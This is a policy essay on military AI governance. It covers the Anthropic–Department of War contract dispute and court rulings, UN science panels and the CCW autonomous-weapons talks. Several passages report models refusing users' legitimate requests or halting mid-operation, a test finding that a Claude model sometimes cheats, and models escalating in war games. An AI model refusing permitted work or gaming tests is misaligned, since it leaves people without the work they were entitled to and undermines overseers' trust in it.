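The law of armed conflict governs how armies fight, and the UN Charter governs when states may use force, but neither deals with software that accidentally makes a war more likely or more intense. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or recommends that soldiers fire back. Crootof adds that language models have tended to escalate in war games.

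For now this is mostly a forecast. War games are a poor guide to what officers do with a model's advice, and political leaders made the decision to attack Iran. The Iran war does suggest that fast targeting can distort judgement even when nothing malfunctions. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. In July, Cooper reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war continued.

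### Commercial models in military systems

In 2024 Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* that the debate over dangerous AI models had concentrated on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected the surveillance and targeting that armies were already doing. They doubted that compute thresholds would help, because even a small model can contribute to a bad strike. They also warned that commercial models learn from personal data that an enemy could exploit, and that building them into military networks gives attackers new ways in. They suggested that armies might have to keep their systems separate from commercial models altogether.

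The United States instead uses commercial models, with Claude in Maven and its competitors following it onto classified networks. An army that trained its own language model would probably get a weaker one that fewer people had tested. But a commercial supplier is a poor substitute for a regulator. Crootof notes that the law shields military contractors from product liability, so they lose little when a product fails, and that they normally have every incentive to overstate what it can do. Anthropic was an exception in insisting on contract limits.

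Open-weight models make supplier limits even weaker. The systems that Simmons-Edler and colleagues list include the American Defense Llama and the Chinese army's ChatBIT, both built on Meta's freely downloadable Llama models. Meta had little practical means of enforcing its terms of use against the Chinese army.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a different test for which military systems need extra oversight. The system must depend on machine learning that brings specific risks, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar surroundings, and must contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force, with or without a human supervisor. Lavender, as the officers described it, would qualify, as would Maven's vision models and Claude when it advises on a strike. A language model that only translates manuals or orders spare parts would not qualify, no matter how capable it was.

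## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

Anthropic's contract terms for military customers had always banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Department of War demanded that Anthropic drop both bans. When Anthropic refused, the department declared the company a risk to national security. Two courts have since issued opposite rulings on whether that was legal.

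### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the terms for military customers were looser than the commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The department knew about the two remaining bans and seemed comfortable with them. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

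The bans existed only as written terms. Anthropic cannot see what the department asks Claude, and it cannot change or switch off a model on the department's systems. If an officer broke the terms, the company would have to hear about it from somebody else.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy when he instructed officials, in a memorandum, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

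Under such a term, the buyer may do anything the law allows, and the supplier can't add prohibitions of its own. The public's protection then depends entirely on the law. American law has no general ban on autonomous weapons, and the department itself writes the main policy on them, Directive 3000.09, and can change it. The department could therefore promise to act lawfully and still be free to do at least one of the things Anthropic wanted to rule out.

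### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first would treat Anthropic as a danger to military systems and the second would treat it as essential to national security.

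Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude even for unrelated work, such as checking invoices.

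Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It relied on a four-page risk memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The war with Iran began the day after the announcement, while Claude was still part of Maven. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic argued in court that it was contradictory to require the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning contractors from using it. This makes it harder to claim that Claude was an urgent danger. The department could reply that it already depended too much on a supplier it didn't trust, and that nobody can replace such a system immediately.

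### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, review decisions under one of them.

| | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit (No. 26-1049) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
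| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Government actions under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation | The exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department by 2 to 1, 25 September |

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, interpreted the older law as aimed at covert sabotage. She held that a company that openly insists on a contract term, even stubbornly, is not an adversary trying to subvert a system. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. By the summer the government had stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that many defence software suppliers could attempt the same thing, and that the department tests each new Claude model before using it.

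She also found that officials had skipped required steps. For example, Michael wrote a risk assessment that should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. She held that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She did not require the department to buy Claude, and wrote that it could choose its own supplier.

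The D.C. Circuit had signalled a different view in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a war.

In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's summary that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant something. On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse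 certain tasks is manipulating it to deny a function.

The majority accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude mainly through training, but did not find this reassuring. The department will need newer models, and each will come with whatever behaviour the company has trained into it. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's restrictions had already stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. In the one such case that Lin describes in detail, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

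Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she concluded that "manipulate" also refers to deceptive, hostile acts. This is the more natural reading, although Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. Her point about consequences is stronger, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could cover any of these developers. She wrote that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

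The different laws explain much of the split. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the difference in laws doesn't explain the disagreement over free speech. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, and relied partly on Michael's complaint that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Part of this disagreement may come from what each court was reviewing. A refused contract term is a plausible reason to exclude a supplier from military systems, but a poor reason to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with that supplier.

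### Where the case stands

As of December 2026, the department's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law remains in force. It covers the department's own systems and contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling blocked the wider measures, so a defence contractor may still use Claude for its civilian customers.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and the litigation could continue for years. The government had also appealed an earlier, temporary order by Lin, but both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

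Other officials wanted to work with the company. Lin cites news reports that the department's National Security Agency began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April. The deployment makes it harder to believe that the whole department regarded Anthropic as a saboteur, though an agency might accept more risk from a model with unusual hacking ability than from other models.

### The department's case

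The department's main argument is about who has the authority to decide. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but not the chief executive of a software company. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He says it can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

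Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also quotes the majority on a practical worry, that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause operations to fail. If a unit relied on Claude to sort intercepted messages during a rescue, and the model refused halfway through because it misclassified the task as domestic surveillance, soldiers could die.

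This is a good reason to test a model's refusals thoroughly, but it has little to do with the contract. Deleting the two bans would not change how Anthropic had trained Claude, and a supplier that accepted "any lawful use" could still deliver a model that refused too much. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The best evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in operations is a court declaration by Michael. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders told officials that the government would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Lin correctly treated this as an offer of flexibility. But a phone call to San Francisco would not help an air-defence crew with 90 seconds to stop a missile, and a company that decides such requests one by one does have a role in operations.

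According to Fox News, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the dispute was about who may set limits, not about anything the department planned to do. Anthropic could then argue that the department would lose little by agreeing, while the department could reply that if it accepted two limits from one supplier, the next might ask for many more.

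### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each ban. It said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. This is a claim about current models, so the company could drop the ban if later ones proved reliable enough. Gray Swan's finding that even a newer Claude model sometimes cheats gives the claim some support, although those tests did not involve weapons.

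A manufacturer often knows the limits of its product better than the customer. An aircraft maker, for example, can specify a maximum load without usurping the air force's authority. But the department also tests Claude, under conditions that Anthropic may never see, and could reasonably want to judge for itself when the model is ready.

On surveillance, Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law did not anticipate. If an agency lawfully bought phone-location records and collected public posts for a million Americans, its analysts might have time to study a few hundred people, but a language model could write a profile of all million. The agency would have broken no law, but people would have lost the protection that the shortage of analysts used to give them. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than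 its user intended.

Whether the government should be allowed to compile those profiles is a political question, and knowing how to build language models gives a company no special authority to answer it. The department's argument about democracy is therefore stronger against the surveillance ban than against the weapons ban. However, the targets of domestic surveillance are also the voters who are supposed to hold the government to account, so an administration that used the profiles against its critics could weaken the democratic control that the department's argument depends on.

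### Whether a supplier's limits are undemocratic

The claim that private limits on an army are a failure of democratic control depends on how easily the army can switch suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that the department could choose not to buy the model. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth had said there were many. Under those conditions, Anthropic controlled only the army's use of Claude. That would change if one company had a model that no other company could match, or if every supplier insisted on the same bans.

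Yet a supplier's right to set such terms doesn't depend on whether they are wise. If a supplier banned the use of its model to defend Taiwan because it feared losing customers in China, many people who support Anthropic's limits would be appalled, and would probably feel some sympathy for Hegseth's view of who should decide. Companies can also change their terms privately and for commercial reasons, as Anthropic did when it dropped most of its other restrictions on military use.

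But "elected government" includes Congress as well as the president and the officials he appoints, and the "any lawful use" policy came from a department memorandum. Lin and Henderson both concluded that Congress wrote the supply chain laws to stop sabotage. If so, the department used them for a purpose Congress never approved. Former civilian heads of the armed services and retired senior officers supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, so at least some people with experience running the military did not see its position as a threat to civilian control.

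The democratic objection is right that a company should not be the main source of limits on an army, but that does not mean there should be no limits. The objection is a good argument for Congress to decide what the army may do with AI. Until Congress does, the department's position leaves most of that decision to the department itself.

### Contracts in place of regulation

Anthropic had to rely on a contract for its two bans because AI laws such as SB 53 and the EU AI Act mostly do not cover military use. General law, including the Constitution and the law of armed conflict, still applies, but neither ban simply repeated an existing legal prohibition.

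A contract is a weak substitute for regulation. An American whose messages Claude had analysed would normally have no right to enforce Anthropic's terms, and would probably never learn of the analysis. The terms also bind the buyer only as long as it wants the product. The two bans were in place for about two years, and nobody has shown that the department broke them, but Anthropic had no means of checking.

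The department could also find other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal message that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer. The January policy applies to every AI contract, so the eight companies that agreed in May to put their systems on classified networks presumably accepted "any lawful use". Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity.

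A government that refuses to buy from a company is using ordinary market power, but the designation also penalised Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, says the D.C. Circuit has turned a defence against foreign espionage into a potential means of coercing suppliers. If the ruling stands, a smaller company with one large military customer would be reckless to insist on similar limits. Other governments may well negotiate more patiently, since this is a single dispute with an administration that was unusually hostile to the supplier. But they would have the same bargaining advantage whenever several companies were competing for the work.

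Removing the military exclusion from a frontier law would not have resolved the dispute, because both of Anthropic's bans concern what the military does, while laws like SB 53 mainly concern how a developer tests and documents its models. A full report on Claude's dangers would not stop an agency from using it to profile protesters. Neither a frontier law nor Anthropic's terms would cover a weapon that runs on another contractor's small vision model.

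Congress could limit specific uses of AI by law. The Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons and military AI come closer to this than the three main frontier bills, which mostly concern how companies develop and release models. A ban on a specific use would apply to every model, narrow or frontier, and the department could not avoid it by changing suppliers.

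## The United Nations: a civilian science panel and separate talks on weapons

A law from Congress would bind only the American military. Limiting several countries' militaries requires an international agreement, and governments mostly discuss such agreements at the United Nations. A scientific panel and an annual conference there deal with civilian AI, while diplomats discuss military AI in separate meetings, only one of which has a mandate to draft rules.

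### The limit on the science panel

In September 2024, governments agreed in the non-binding Global Digital Compact to set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the details by consensus in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution's opening paragraph limits both bodies to "the non-military domain" and adds that their activities "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes".

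Negotiators tightened this limit over the summer of 2025:

1. In the second revised draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), from June, the words "non-military domain" described only the Compact.
2. In the United Nations draft of 24 June, they wrote that the resolution itself did not touch the development or use of AI for military purposes. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* lists this among the additions.
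3. In the United Nations draft of 17 July, they extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue.

The July change had the largest effect. Without that change, the panel could have argued that the resolution creating it was about civilian AI but did not restrict what the panel studied.

The drafts do not name the governments that asked for these changes, and most of the talks were held in private. According to Tech Policy Press, negotiators invited civil society, academics and industry only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes disputes over how much influence governments should have on the panel and its membership, but none over the military limit.

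Few governments probably objected to limiting the panel to non-military AI. A US-sponsored General Assembly resolution on safe AI, from March 2024, was also limited to the non-military domain. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, from December 2024, excludes civilian AI. By 2025 this division was customary, so no single state would have had to force it on the others.

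Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned that the limit could exclude many dual-use systems with clear consequences for human rights. The final wording is a little better than the group feared, because it excludes AI "for military purposes" rather than every model an army might buy.

### What the panel may examine

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

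The panel reviews existing research and produces an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can't recommend a ban or a compute threshold. Its mandate covers all civilian AI, from frontier models to benefit-scoring programs.

For example, the panel is allowed to describe how well a model finds software flaws, how criminals might use it, and whether hospitals could install fixes in time, but it cannot study how an army uses the same model to attack a power grid. A targeting platform such as Maven is outside the panel's remit, even if any computer scientist on the panel could explain why the platform's vision models fail.

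The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, when the Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva with about 4,000 delegates, according to The Stack. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) say the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the everyday harms of existing systems in much less depth. They also object that the panel warns about developers assessing their own products but relies heavily on developers' evidence.

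If they are right about the emphasis, the panel is not yet covering the broader issues that Bengio's safety report left to it. It has time to correct this, since its first report was preliminary and the panel can issue briefs on any civilian topic.

Lifting the military limit would not by itself have added much to that report. The panel reviews published research, so it has little to review when armies keep their error rates secret. The UN's list of the panel members' backgrounds includes academia, companies, civil society and the technical community, but not the armed forces.

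### Votes and declarations on military AI

Governments have addressed military AI in the General Assembly, at a separate series of summits and in an American declaration. None of the resulting texts is legally binding.

| Date | Text | Support | Notable states that opposed it or stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, summit in The Hague | About 60 states, including the US and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
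| November 2023 | US-led Political Declaration | More than 50 states by late 2024 | Russia, China |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for action, summit in Seoul | About 60 states, including the US | China |
| November 2025 | UN committee resolution on military AI | 166 for, 5 against, 5 abstentions | Against: US, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Burundi |
| November 2025 | UN committee resolution on AI in nuclear command | 115 for, 8 against, 44 abstentions | Against: the same five, plus the UK, France and Argentina |
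| February 2026 | Declaration, summit in A Coruña | 35 of 85 states present | US, China |
| October 2026 | UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstentions | Against: US, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus |

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the most practical of these texts. States that endorse it say they will review new systems for legality, test them throughout their service life, train the people who use them, and make sure someone can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It covers military AI generally, including decision support. But each state judges its own compliance, and a statement on human control of nuclear decisions that appeared in an early version was gone by November 2023.

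The Netherlands started the summits, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), partly to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons, according to Just Security. Support has since fallen. Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons* reports that nearly 60 of almost 100 countries endorsed the Seoul blueprint, which calls for human control over nuclear weapons. At A Coruña, only 35 of 85 signed a statement of principles, according to BTW Media. Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, who said the speed of Russia and China made it urgent both to develop military AI and to use it responsibly. Most of the governments there evidently considered developing it more urgent than using it responsibly, or at least did not want to sign something their rivals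 hadn't.

The nuclear votes are hard to interpret. The United States, Britain and France signed the Seoul blueprint (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Fourteen months later, all three voted against a UN resolution that asked nuclear-armed states to ensure human control immediately. China refused to sign in Seoul, but two months later its president agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These governments seem to disagree less about whether humans should control that decision than about who may ask them to commit to it.

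The American position on military AI in general changed more clearly. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) notes that the United States voted for a similar resolution in 2024. In 2025 its delegation objected to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", although the main practical effect of that year's resolution was to arrange a three-day meeting.

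That meeting took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. Klare (2026) calls it the first UN gathering on AI in the military domain and reports that the United States did not attend. The General Assembly had asked for "a written factual summary", according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, so the participants were not there to negotiate.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The talks most likely to produce law are about autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. The treaty has 128 parties and they make decisions by consensus, so any party can block one.

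In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair produced a draft and revised it after each round. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did.

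The next step was a conference in Geneva in November 2026. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan for it by Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, with 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Six days after he released the plan, 163 countries voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee for negotiations on an instrument. The year before, a milder resolution had received 156 votes, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots.

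The plan did not survive the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reconstructs how the text changed:

1. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".
2. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which would mainly restate existing law and add new rules "where appropriate".
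3. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text was an agreement to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
4. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument and then recommend whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a binding instrument.

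Løvold, who favours a treaty, treats the change of verb as a serious defeat, but it may matter less than he thinks. In 2019 Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments adopted a binding treaty five years later. The consensus rule is a much bigger obstacle, because the states that refused a mandate for a treaty in 2026 can also refuse the treaty in 2028.

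### The United States, Russia and China

The United States prefers voluntary guidelines. It had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Caution about the wording of a ban is reasonable, because ships already carry guns that fire at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot, and a careless definition might forbid them. Negotiators can address this by writing exceptions into a binding treaty.

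Russia argues that the existing law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons and that any new text must take account of states' defence interests. It also blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

China was not among the five states that voted no in October. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what their makers expected. If a weapon must have all these features to count, China could accept such a ban without giving up anything it is likely to build, since few armies would want a weapon that nobody could stop.

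Supporters of stricter rules could negotiate outside the CCW and proceed by majority. Governments did that for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and got binding treaties that the United States, Russia and China have never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could still stop many armies from buying them and make using them more embarrassing for countries that don't join. The choice between such a treaty and a weak text that all three powers accept depends on how weak that text is, which nobody will know before 2028.

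### What the split gained

Defenders of the split can point out that governments created the science panel by consensus in August 2025, while in November the United States and Russia voted against a resolution that merely encouraged discussion of military AI. The two countries would presumably also have opposed a panel free to examine their military use of AI.

But they could not have blocked it, because neither has a veto in the General Assembly, and the 166 votes for the November resolution suggest that a panel with a wider remit could have passed easily. The limit helped to secure unanimity, but American support did not last. The Inquirer reported that when the panel's members were up for appointment, a US representative said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. The American government also missed the Dialogue's launch, although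 Microsoft and Meta took part, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

Limiting the panel to civilian AI may also have protected its independence. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, but Oweke explains that they gave the AI panel wide freedom over its methods and outputs. They probably would not have given that freedom to scientists who could write about their weapons.

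Separate talks also involve people who understand weapons. A military lawyer, unlike an expert on hiring software, can say whether a proposed definition would cover a missile-defence gun. India supports using the established Geneva process but told the June meeting that the growing number of parallel military talks carries a "real risk of fragmentation" and of competing sets of rules, NDTV reported.

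### Systems between the tracks

No UN body has the job of assessing a general-purpose model across both its civilian and military uses. Suppose an army and an ambulance service use the same model to interpret drone images, and the army discovers that it mistakes people lying on the ground for debris when there is dust in the air. The ambulance service needs to know this, but the science panel is not allowed to study the army's use, and the army has no duty to tell anyone. Diplomats in the disarmament talks could discuss the battlefield risk without ever hearing that an ambulance service uses the same model.

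SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, counts the panel among the efforts to understand how civilian AI affects peace and security. This suggests a modest workaround. The panel could study a commercial model's reliability or hacking ability as part of assessing a civilian product, and armies could read the results, though they would still not share information with the panel.

Countries have a UN forum for discussing decision-support software, which is more widely used than autonomous weapons, but there is no prospect of rules for it. The UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI focused on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, and the three-day June meeting covered targeting and decision-making tools. The Geneva experts have a mandate to draft something, but their two years of drafting are on autonomous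 weapons, so Maven falls outside their talks, just as it falls outside the Pentagon's directive.

### The comparison with chemical weapons

Governments have regulated civilian and military uses of a technology together before. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers both, with a single inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The treaty defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for one, counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose and in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine and some military uses, such as rocket fuel.

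Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. Governments must declare any plant that makes more than a tonne of it a year, and inspectors may visit if the plant makes more than ten. The inspectors' organisation would also investigate if thiodiglycol missing from an ink factory turned up in a shell. It verified the destruction of armies' chemical weapons stockpiles, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared weapons in July 2023.

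A definition based on purpose would suit dual-use AI. A single organisation could also track a model from its developer to the armies that buy it, which no UN body can do now.

The chemical weapons inspections are harder to copy for AI. Inspectors can spot a missing tonne of chemicals in a factory's accounts, but stealing a copy of a model's weights leaves no such gap because the original stays in place. Chemical inspectors also look for weapons that no member's army may have. Hardly any government wants to ban all military AI, so AI inspectors would have to judge how an army uses a lawful tool on classified networks. A ban on one kind of autonomous weapon would give them a clearer target, though a software update might turn a permitted weapon into a forbidden one overnight.

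Military incentives also differ between chemical weapons and AI. The United States and the Soviet Union, which owned most of the world's chemical weapons, had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks, partly because their generals saw little use for them. Commanders who relied on Maven in Iran probably see more use for AI.
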